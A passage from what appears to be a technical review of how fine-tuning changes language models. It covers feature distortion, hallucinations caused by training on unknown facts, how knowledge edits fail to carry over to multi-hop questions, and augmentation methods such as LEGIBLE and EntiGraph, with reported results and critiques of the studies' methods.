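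Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on inputs unlike its new training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this can happen even if pre-training has already found the right features. A version of their argument needs only two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model combines them into one feature and multiplies that by a final weight $v$, called the *head*:

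$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2).$$

Suppose that the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$ and that pre-training has found the ideal feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The new task needs a new head, which starts at $v = 0$. All the fine-tuning examples have $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the right answer is 1 and the loss is $L = (v b_1 - 1)^2$. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2(v b_1 - 1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_1} = 2(v b_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_2} = 0.$$

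In *linear probing*, where only the head changes, $v$ rises to 1 and the model is right for every input. In full fine-tuning, $v$ and $b_1$ rise together while $b_2$ stays the same. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends when $v b_1 = 1$. Solving the two equations gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model is right on its training examples, but for the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

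The head had to grow, and the feature changed along with it, but only in the direction that the training data covered. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. To avoid it, they train the head alone first and then the whole network. In the example, $v$ is already 1 when full fine-tuning starts, so the loss is zero and the weights don't change.

Their experiments were on images. For instance, they trained models to recognise objects in sketches and tested them on photographs and paintings. The table gives average accuracy.

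| What training changed | Images like the training set | Ten shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The head, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The remedy has better support than the explanation, which predicts that fine-tuning should move only the features of familiar images by much. In one of the original study's datasets, those features moved by 0.0188 on average, and the features of shifted images moved by 0.0167, nearly as far. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) studied CLIP and found no significant difference in how far the features of familiar and shifted images moved. On one dataset, the features of the shifted images moved more.

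*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to language models. After the head-only stage, the model's predictions are more accurate and the head's weights are larger. Both reduce how much the features change later, which agrees with the theory. However, the argument applies only when the head starts out wrong, as it does when someone turns a language model into a classifier. A model that answers questions in words normally keeps its pre-trained output layer, so feature distortion is probably a smaller part of the problem there.

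The effect of fine-tuning also varies with the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one dataset at a time and tested it on different datasets for the same task. The fine-tuned models did as well as the original model or better on classification tasks, such as detecting paraphrases, but worse at summarising and writing questions. They also gained little from examples in the prompt, and those trained on classification usually failed at generating text. Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompts helped models trained on generation tasks keep more of their general ability.

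Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers better because it has only a few possible answers. Their scoring method may exaggerate the difference, though. It measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. The training summaries were single sentences, and a model that has learned to write such short summaries will score badly against longer reference summaries even if it understands the articles as well as before.

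### When the training questions contain unfamiliar facts

Question training can also make a model worse at recalling facts it previously recalled easily. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, traced this to training questions whose answers the model didn't know. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question using ten prompts with different solved examples, and collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories, then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time and tested it on other questions from all four.

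| Category | Correct answers before training | Test accuracy at the best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer with every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Top answer with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only among the samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | None | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The overall scores are low partly because 36% of the questions were unknown to the model. On highly known test questions, the model trained on unknown facts was right 95.6% of the time at its best point in training but only 55.8% of the time after 50 passes through the training data, so it had lost access to facts it could reliably give before.

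The damage came late because the model was slow to learn unknown answers. At the best stopping point, it had fitted most of the known training examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a regression over many training mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

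Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the known and unknown examples the model has learned to answer. The equation fitted well ($R^2 = 0.86$), and the pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of question absent from training. Learning unfamiliar answers about where places are could therefore lead to more errors about who founded companies.

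The best training questions were those the model answered correctly only some of the time ("maybe known"). Training on these instead of highly known facts raised accuracy on other "maybe known" questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on highly known ones. This is good evidence that training on questions can make a model more reliable on facts it already partly recalls.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, seem to recommend the opposite, training on the best-known facts. In two 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on the better-known half of a dataset beat fine-tuning on the other half by 4–7% and matched fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The two studies don't really conflict, because the better-known half of a dataset probably includes many facts that the model recalls only sometimes.

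Ghosal and colleagues also show that a fact needn't be new to do harm. In their artificial data, every training question concerned a fact from pre-training, but some facts had appeared much less often than others. When a model has only a weak link from a person to an occupation, it can lower its loss by ignoring the name and giving a common occupation, such as "actor". In their one-layer model, the stored strength of a fact with subject $s$ and answer $a$ is

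$$S = \phi(a)^{\top} W_V\, \phi(s),$$

where $\phi$ gives the vector for a token and $W_V$ holds the stored associations. The model can answer wrongly once its attention to the subject falls below a constant divided by $S$. Training on weakly stored facts shifts attention from the subject to the type of question, and the weakest facts are then the first to fail. For this reason, training on well-known facts can be better even if the aim is to improve answers about obscure ones.

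### Forgetting, guessing or both

Gekhman's team thought the model probably learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue instead that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They first reproduced the main result by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

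They then taught the model which countries up to a million invented places were in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by at most 4 with codes. Names that were partly code caused drops in between. In a test with 10,000 places, the model forgot more real facts when the type of name was closer to real cities in the original model's hidden states.

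A simple model of memory predicts this. Let $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ be the vectors for a new and an old subject. Training on the new subject with answer $a$ changes the score of an answer $y$ for the old subject by approximately

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\left[u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\right]\,(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors for the answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so learning its country changes Milan's much less.

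The experiment doesn't fully rule out a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess for anything that looks like a city and treat random codes as a separate case. Stronger evidence for interference is that the hidden states of real places drifted about twice as far when the model learned city-like names as when it learned codes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts, which either interference or a habit of guessing could explain.

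If the aim is only to bring out existing knowledge, Kaplan and colleagues suggest protecting that knowledge by training the attention layers and freezing the rest. Their model learned only 1% of the answers it didn't already know and kept 93.1% accuracy on other known facts, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, the method cut the loss of known facts from 7.4 points to 0.9, although a judge preferred the model's answers somewhat less often than those produced after ordinary fine-tuning.

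In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found signs of the guessing habit in longer answers. They split the answers in an instruction dataset into single claims, tested which ones Qwen3 4B could recall before fine-tuning, and made versions of the dataset with different shares of known claims. After fine-tuning, the models wrote biographies of 500 real people.

| Known claims in training answers | Requests declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
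|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each of the three versions contained 302 refusals, so the difference in declined requests came from the other answers. When those answers included claims the model couldn't recall, it apparently learned to write biographies whether or not it knew the person. Interference between similar names wouldn't obviously cause this change in when the model answers, but both mechanisms may well operate.

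The model trained only on known claims was more reliable, but it produced far fewer correct statements, and some of its higher score comes from declining the hardest requests. Gekhman's team saw the same trade-off when they replaced unknown training answers with "I don't know". That model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% of all questions, while a model that answered every question got 43.0% right.

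### Checking that the gain is real

An increase in accuracy after question training can come from better recall, memorised answers, better guesses or just a more suitable answer format. To separate these, the tester should sort facts by how well the original model recalls them, using several prompts and repeated samples, before choosing any training questions. The split between training and test must then be by fact. If a question about Anya's university is in the training set, a reworded version of it can't be in the test set. Four groups of facts are useful:

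| Before training | In the training questions? | What a change in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Partly known | No | A rise suggests better recall |
| Highly known | No | A fall suggests forgetting or interference |
| Unknown | Yes | A rise suggests that the model is memorising new answers |
| Unknown | No | A rise suggests leaked answers, better guessing or a poor initial test |

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unknown facts outside the training set never exceeded 3.2%, so leaks and guesses can't explain much of the improvement on partly known facts.

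Tests of what a model knows need a baseline for guessing, because training on questions can teach the model which answers are common. In the invented biographies, always answering "New York" to questions about where someone worked would be right 13.7% of the time. The tester can also replace the name in each question with an invented one. If the model still gives the same answer, it is probably responding to the type of question.

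To check for a format effect, the tester should compare the fine-tuned model with the original model given a few solved examples. Without examples, the original may have learned the answer but continue the text in some other way. The tester should also use a separate set of questions to decide when to stop training, because picking the best of many checkpoints by test score would exaggerate the gain.

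## Fine-tuning a model to add new facts

Training on questions can bring out facts that a model already holds, but it still has to learn the facts it lacks. Fine-tuning on text that states a new fact usually teaches a model to repeat the fact, but often not to use it. In one experiment, a model learned the false statement that the Russian skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, it answered "Latvia".

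The training loss helps explain this answer. The training sentence teaches the model to produce "Latvia" after the skater's name and "is a citizen of". But to answer the question, the model must represent Latvia as the subject of a second lookup partway through its layers, without writing the country's name. The loss on the training sentence doesn't measure whether it can do that.

### Editing a fact and following its consequences

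The first systematic evidence came from *knowledge editing*, which changes chosen facts in a model's weights and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Meng and colleagues used one such method, ROME, to give GPT a false location for the Space Needle. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers.

Researchers used to test an edit by asking for the new fact in different words and checking that unrelated facts had not changed. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added questions whose answers should change because of the edit. It started from chains of two to four facts, all of which GPT-J could recall, and altered at least one fact in each chain. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.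 The table gives GPT-J's scores, and a chain question counts as correct if the model gets any of three phrasings right.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain question, immediate answer | Chain question, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The drop from 40.5% to about 7% probably overstates the damage. The original chains consist of real facts about well-known things, so the first and last names may appear together in training text, whereas no document links WALL-E to Beijing through James Watt. But the gap between 96.2% recall and 7.0% use is too large for this to explain.

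*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested more kinds of consequence with a benchmark called RippleEdits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should also say that Prince is that sibling's brother, and it should name the new sibling when asked about Prince by his full name. The tests counted only edits that had worked, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same person. However, GPT-2 edited with ROME correctly answered only about 38% of questions that combined the edited fact with another one, and 27% of questions whose answers followed from the edited fact by a logical rule.

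Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, outperformed ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 points on Llama. The prompt can contain the same fact as the edit, so how a model receives a fact seems to affect what it can do with it.

### The same facts in the weights or in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with larger sets of invented facts. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or placed the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same test questions. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option, without showing it the options.

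On Berglund's dataset of fictitious celebrities, the model was nearly perfect at reversed facts when the dataset was in its prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four possible names would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose names it had been trained to produce after a description, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a learned bias as well as a missing association.

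Putting a fact in the prompt avoids the reversal problem because the name and the description are both in the text. When a question gives the description, the model can use attention to find where it appeared earlier and copy the name next to it, whether the name came before or after the description.

The prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. One dataset contained 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test question was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The researchers suspected that unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the prompt also fell considerably.

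Another test used syllogisms. Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to choose the right statement about troff and yomp from six options. After fine-tuning, it scored somewhat above chance, possibly because word associations are enough to solve some syllogisms. It did much better with in-context learning.

The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Its 2,200 short articles gave each category properties and a place in a hierarchy. Putting articles in the prompt again worked better overall than fine-tuning, although the prompt held only an eighth of them. Unlike with the celebrities, fine-tuning scored above chance on reversals, and other facts in the training data may have helped. If the data includes both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the second statement gives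 the model another way to get from eagles to birds.

Neither method did well when the training text gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the prompt than after fine-tuning. How much a prompt helps therefore depends on how well the model can use a long one.

### Training on inferences made in context

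Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, and they added these inferences to the fine-tuning text. They used a *local* prompt to request rephrasings and reversals of one sentence at a time, and a *global* prompt, which included the whole dataset, to request the consequences of one document. Models fine-tuned on the expanded data scored nearly perfectly on the celebrity reversals and beat in-context learning in many of the other tests.

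Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences also helped. If a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first, so it learns little from the second. When the statements are separate training examples, the model has to predict each one from its weights.

The local prompt contained examples of reversals, so the expanded text probably included many of the reversed facts used in the test. The model inferred these while the original facts were in its prompt, and fine-tuning then stored the results. The gains therefore don't show that fine-tuning itself had become better at inference. The method is useful in practice, but it covers only the inferences someone thought to generate.

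### A different result for patterns

In-context learning doesn't always generalise better. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages, each made of strings that follow a fixed grammar. They scored a model by how often it assigned a lower loss to a grammatical string $s$ than to an ungrammatical one $s'$ that differed by a single edit:

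$$\text{AUC} = P\left[\,\text{loss}(s) < \text{loss}(s')\,\right].$$

With enough examples, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In-context learning was usually worse, and its results varied widely between models. To test transfer, the researchers changed the grammar one rule at a time. The two methods performed about equally on the changed grammars, doing well only on the one closest to the original.

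In Lampinen's study, reversing a fact requires the model to apply a relation it learned in pre-training, such as "less" as the opposite of "more", to new information. This study instead tests changes to an invented grammar, which a model can't predict from its pre-training, so a prompt has no comparable advantage. This study's models were also smaller, with at most 13 billion parameters, and had no instruction training.

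The studies agree that unfamiliar vocabulary hurts performance. In-context learning was worst when Ghosh and colleagues built the language from tokens that rarely appear in pre-training data, and nonsense names similarly hurt Gemini. On MNLI, a set of ordinary English sentence pairs, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning transferred better than in-context learning. Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning for facts and their consequences therefore may not hold for other kinds of task.

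### Two new facts that do not combine

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models after fine-tuning. They trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts from a biomedical database, and repeated the experiment with facts about academic papers. The models had known no more than 6% of these facts beforehand. For example, one pair of facts is that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question is which drug targets the proteins that embryos express.

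The models recalled 97–100% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of the chained questions. The table shows the biomedical results for three Qwen2.5 models. The last two columns are explained below.

| Model size | Single facts | Chained, immediate answer | Chained, chain of thought | Patch from another question | Patch from the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
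| 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The chain-of-thought scores are surprisingly low. If the 7B model could write out each fact as reliably as it answered the training questions, it would get about 99% of the chains right. Some answers may have failed only because they lacked the required label. The models had also trained on only one question for each fact, while Balesni's models saw 30 paraphrases and could combine their facts in writing. Part of the failure probably comes from the difficulty with unfamiliar wording that Jang and colleagues found, not from combining facts.

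The models scored much higher, 77–98%, on a second task, which asked what two facts have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. Both training questions have this same answer, so a model can get it right by repeating the answer it learned in training.

### Moving a fact between layers

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used a form of patching they call *self-patching*. They first ran the model on the chained question and saved the hidden states of the first entity ("embryo") at every layer. They then ran the same question again, overwrote that entity's state at one layer with its saved state from another, and let the remaining layers run. They repeated this for every pair of layers. The patch uses only states the model computed from the same question, so if the answer becomes correct, the model must have had the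 information it needed.

They also tracked this process during training, in separate runs that each taught a model only the facts behind one question. Before the model had memorised the facts, almost no patch helped. Around the time it memorised them, patches between certain layers began to produce the right answer, although the unpatched model still failed. With further training, patches worked between more pairs of layers. In some runs, the model eventually answered correctly without a patch, while in others the number of working pairs stopped growing before that happened.

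Dai and colleagues attribute the halt to a vanishing gradient. If the model gives the right answer probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that answer's score $z$ before the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

The gradient shrinks from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, where training on the fact barely changes the weights. On this account, the model memorises the fact in layers where it is easy to learn, and the gradient nearly vanishes before the model stores the fact in the layers that chained questions depend on.

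This explains why learning slows down, but not why more learning would help. Training on single facts never rewards the model for combining them, however large the gradient. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial world, continued training helped only when the second fact was a practised one. The small runs also have a weakness, because the answer to the chained question was also the answer to one of the few training questions. A model trained on little else could give that answer without combining any facts.

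### What the best layer pair can prove

The patched scores in the table come from choosing the best layers after seeing the results. A question counts as recovered if *any* pair of layers produces the right answer. The 3B model has 36 layers, which gives 1,260 patches that change something. Suppose that each had a 0.05% chance of hitting the right answer by luck, independently of the others. At least one would succeed on

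$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{1260} \approx 47\%$$

of the questions. The actual search rescued 48% of the questions that the 3B model had missed. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so 1,260 patches are worth far fewer independent attempts, and luck probably explains much less than this. But the calculation shows how a large search can turn a tiny success rate into an impressive one.

The control experiment patched in a state from an unrelated question, which raised the 3B model's score only from 11.4% to 18.4%. This result is inconclusive because the control always wrote the state into the layer it came from, which allowed only 36 attempts per question instead of 1,260.

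Other results are harder to attribute to luck. In a test on chains that a 7B model had failed, patching the entity's name rescued 64% of them, compared with 14% for a random position in the question. The layer pairs that worked best were also less scattered than lucky hits would be. They formed two clusters, one that copied late states into middle layers and one that copied early states there.

Copying a late state into an earlier layer makes the model process it again with the layers in between, much as a looped model would. A genuine rescue could therefore come from the extra computation, the moved information, or both. Extra computation can't explain why some early states worked too, since those patches skip layers.

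The search shows that many failed questions had usable information somewhere in the network, but it doesn't give a procedure for answering them, because nobody knows the best pair until the answer is known. A fairer estimate would choose one pair on some questions and score it on others. Dai and colleagues came closest to this in a training method called *layer-wise representation self-distillation* (LRSD). It fixes one pair of layers and adds a loss that pulls the entity's state in the middle layer towards its state in the late one:

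$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LRSD}} = \frac{\lVert h^{\text{middle}} - h^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}.$$

Training treats the late state as fixed and changes only the middle one. Without any patching at test time, accuracy on chained questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in the 3B Qwen model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the 3B Llama model. All twelve comparisons at this setting favoured LRSD, so the effect looks real, but it is far smaller than expected from the patched scores. In a pilot run, pulling a middle layer towards an *earlier* one also helped, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the method works by making facts stored in late layers available sooner.

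### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied an easier case where only the first fact is new. For instance, the model learns that a person is a citizen of Japan and already knows who Japan's head of state is. The main test uses 213 such questions from MQuAKE. The answer is always a fact about the entity the model was trained to give, such as Japan, so the model can't succeed by repeating that entity's name.

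After fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, and they knew 86–91% of the second facts. If the model could use both as reliably as it recalls them, and errors in the two were independent, it would answer between

$$0.97 \times 0.86 \approx 83\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1.00 \times 0.91 = 91\%$$

of the questions. All three models answered about 30%.

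Shi concludes that the models' reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form. The results only partly support this. On the same chains with their original facts, before fine-tuning had changed anything, the models answered just over half of the questions. Roughly 30 to 40 points of the shortfall therefore existed before the edit, and fine-tuning added a little over 20. Some of the original chains may have been easier because the names in them appear together in training text, in which case fine-tuning added less.

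According to Shi, the model has learned to output "Japan", but the second lookup needs a representation of Japan as an entity partway through the network. Shi recorded the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" plus the person's name, and compared it with the state that the original model forms for "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". At layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, the phrase's state was slightly further from the new country's state after fine-tuning than before. It was closer to the new country's state than to the old one's in fewer than four questions out of ten.

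The wrong answers fit this description. In 25–56% of their errors, fine-tuned models gave the new entity itself, such as "Latvia" when the question asked for a language. In others, they gave the answer that was correct for the old entity. One model learned that gelato comes from Portugal but still named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

Shi then patched the original model's state for the new entity into the phrase. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how the model had learned the fact. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Shi avoided the main problem with Dai's search by not looking for the best layer separately for each question. But because the patch supplies the right bridge entity from outside, the result shows only that the second lookup works once the model has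 the bridge in the right form. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model had such a representation anywhere.

### Training the model to read the new fact

Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual loss. Let $h(d)$ be the hidden state at the end of a description $d$, such as "the country of citizenship of" plus the person's name. Let $e$ be the original model's state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence, at the same layer. The *read-equivalent* loss is

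$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h(d) - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}.$$

It falls to zero when the model represents the description exactly as it represents the country. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, holds the same kind of description in place for a few other people, so that they don't all become citizens of Japan. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 3\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}),$$

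where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new sentence and its paraphrases. The training data contains no two-hop questions. Shi chose the layer on separate chains, by finding the point after which the second lookup no longer needs to attend to the description.

The table compares the results with those of other methods, including Dai's LRSD and AlphaEdit, a method related to ROME that is designed to protect the model's other knowledge. The last three columns show how many questions about unrelated facts the model still answered correctly.

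| Method | Two-hop, Qwen2.5 7B | Two-hop, Llama 3 8B | Two-hop, Qwen3 8B | Facts kept, Qwen2.5 | Facts kept, Llama 3 | Facts kept, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54% | 51% | 52% | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 83% | 65% | 75% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% | 55% | 7% | 47% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 92% | 79% | 92% |

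The models combined facts learned with LEGIBLE more often than their own original facts. Accuracy depended on the choice of target, falling to 22–23% when Shi pulled the description towards the vector that makes the model *output* "Japan" and kept everything else the same. Familiar wording doesn't explain the gain, since models trained with LEGIBLE scored 62–69% on questions that contained none of the training descriptions.

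The scoring was lenient because an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in a short output, in either of two question formats. Under a stricter rule, scores fell to 45–53% for LEGIBLE, 11–21% for ordinary fine-tuning and 30–37% for the original facts, but their order stayed the same.

LEGIBLE also helped on Balesni and colleagues' test, which attached invented people to real entities. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE. When the question named the real entity directly, it answered 67%, which is a reasonable upper limit.

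Shi argues that a model's original facts often fail to combine for the same reason. Shi tested this by using LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on facts it had already learned, then asking two-hop questions whose second relation had not appeared in training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%, so repeating a fact in training can make it harder to use even when the fact isn't new.

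### Why Dai's remedy did badly in Shi's test

LRSD improved answers to chained questions in Dai's experiments but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in Shi's. Shi attributes the worse result to LRSD copying a late state, which is closer to a word the model is about to output than to an entity it can look up.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to LRSD, though. Shi used the settings from Dai's study, which had added many new facts to a model at once, whereas each edit in Shi's test replaced one existing fact in a separate training run. Llama kept only 7% of its unrelated facts, which suggests that the settings damaged the model generally. Gentler settings might have worked better. But Dai and colleagues could have missed similar damage in their own models, because they checked only whether the model still recalled the facts they had added.

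The two studies also test different problems. In Shi's main test, the model already learned the second fact in pre-training, probably in many contexts, while in Dai's both facts are new. If the results from Zhang's artificial world carry over, the model fails to use a new second fact because its upper layers never learned to look it up, and a better representation of the bridge wouldn't fix that. LEGIBLE also needs the original model to have a useful representation of the new entity, and the model wouldn't have one for an invented city.

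Some of Shi's results may overstate how easily models use a new *second* fact, because the correct answer was the word that training had just taught the model to say. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81–89% when the edited fact came last in the chain, and LEGIBLE scored 85–89% when both facts had been edited. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models also kept only 26–42% of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, so they may have been giving the new word too often.

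AlphaEdit, which left those other answers almost unchanged, scored only 2–12% when just the second fact or both facts were new. This supports Zhang's explanation, since AlphaEdit changes only early layers. But ROME didn't show this weakness in Cohen's tests on GPT-2, so the pattern may depend on the model or the questions. Either way, a test of whether a model can use a new fact should ask for answers that don't appear in its training text.

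This requirement also limits what we can conclude from training on worked inferences. CaKE, a method that adds practice questions written by another language model, scored 27–34% on Shi's 213 questions, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. It improved only on questions whose answers were already in its training text.

### Old facts that support new ones

Whether a new fact generalizes may also depend on how the model stores the related facts it already knows. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent an arbitrary animal as the emblem of its places, then fine-tuned models on the emblems of some of those places. A model might learn that the emblem of Paris is a crab, with no mention of Europe. If it then gives Munich the same emblem, it has used its knowledge of continents to extend the new fact.

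Across 70 relations, the 11 models often failed to extend the pattern to new places even when they could recall the old facts well. Success on new places was better predicted by how accurately a linear probe could read the old answer, such as the continent, from the place's hidden state before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's score and success on new places was 0.87–0.92. It was still 0.70–0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of examples and answers, and how common the places were in pre-training text. The researchers didn't vary how readable a relation was, so the link may not be causal.

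## Choosing training data so that facts transfer

Methods such as LEGIBLE change the training loss, which requires control over how the model is trained. A team that fine-tunes a commercial model through an online service can usually change only the training text. *Augmentation* adds rewritten or reordered versions of that text, or statements inferred from it, and each kind of addition trains the model to make different predictions.

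Suppose one document says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and another says that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester.

| Method | Example of added text | What it makes explicit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Oasis made its live debut at the Boardwalk. | The same fact in other words | The gains soon level off |
| Reorder | The Boardwalk hosted the first Oasis gig. | The reverse direction | Every fact needs a second version |
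| Generate questions | Where did Oasis first play? The Boardwalk. | The form in which users will ask | It covers only the questions someone generates |
| Link entities | A passage on how Oasis, the Boardwalk and Manchester are connected | Relations between things the text mentions separately | The combinations multiply, and the writer may invent relations |
| Add consequences | Oasis played its first gig in Manchester. | A conclusion from several facts | Any wrong conclusion becomes training text |

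Rewording and shuffling invented biographies made models far better at answering questions about them, and training on reversed text fixed many reversal failures. But only the last two methods train the model to connect Oasis's first gig to Manchester, which no paraphrase of either document would do.

### Turning a few documents into many

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. Their method, *EntiGraph*, produced 455 million tokens from them, in two steps:

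1. GPT-4 reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For each pair and each group of three entities, GPT-4 reads the document again and writes a passage about how they are related in it.

A document with $n$ entities gives

$$\binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{3}$$

combinations, which for 20 entities means 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each request is about something different, so the passages vary more than repeated paraphrases do. EntiGraph works on one document at a time, so linking the two Oasis documents would require giving the writer both.

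The researchers continued pre-training Llama 3 8B on these passages, mixed with ordinary text. The model then answered 4,609 four-option questions about the books from memory, using a chain of thought. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points. Training on the original books instead lowered accuracy. Training on paraphrases improved it more slowly than training on the synthetic passages, though the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases.

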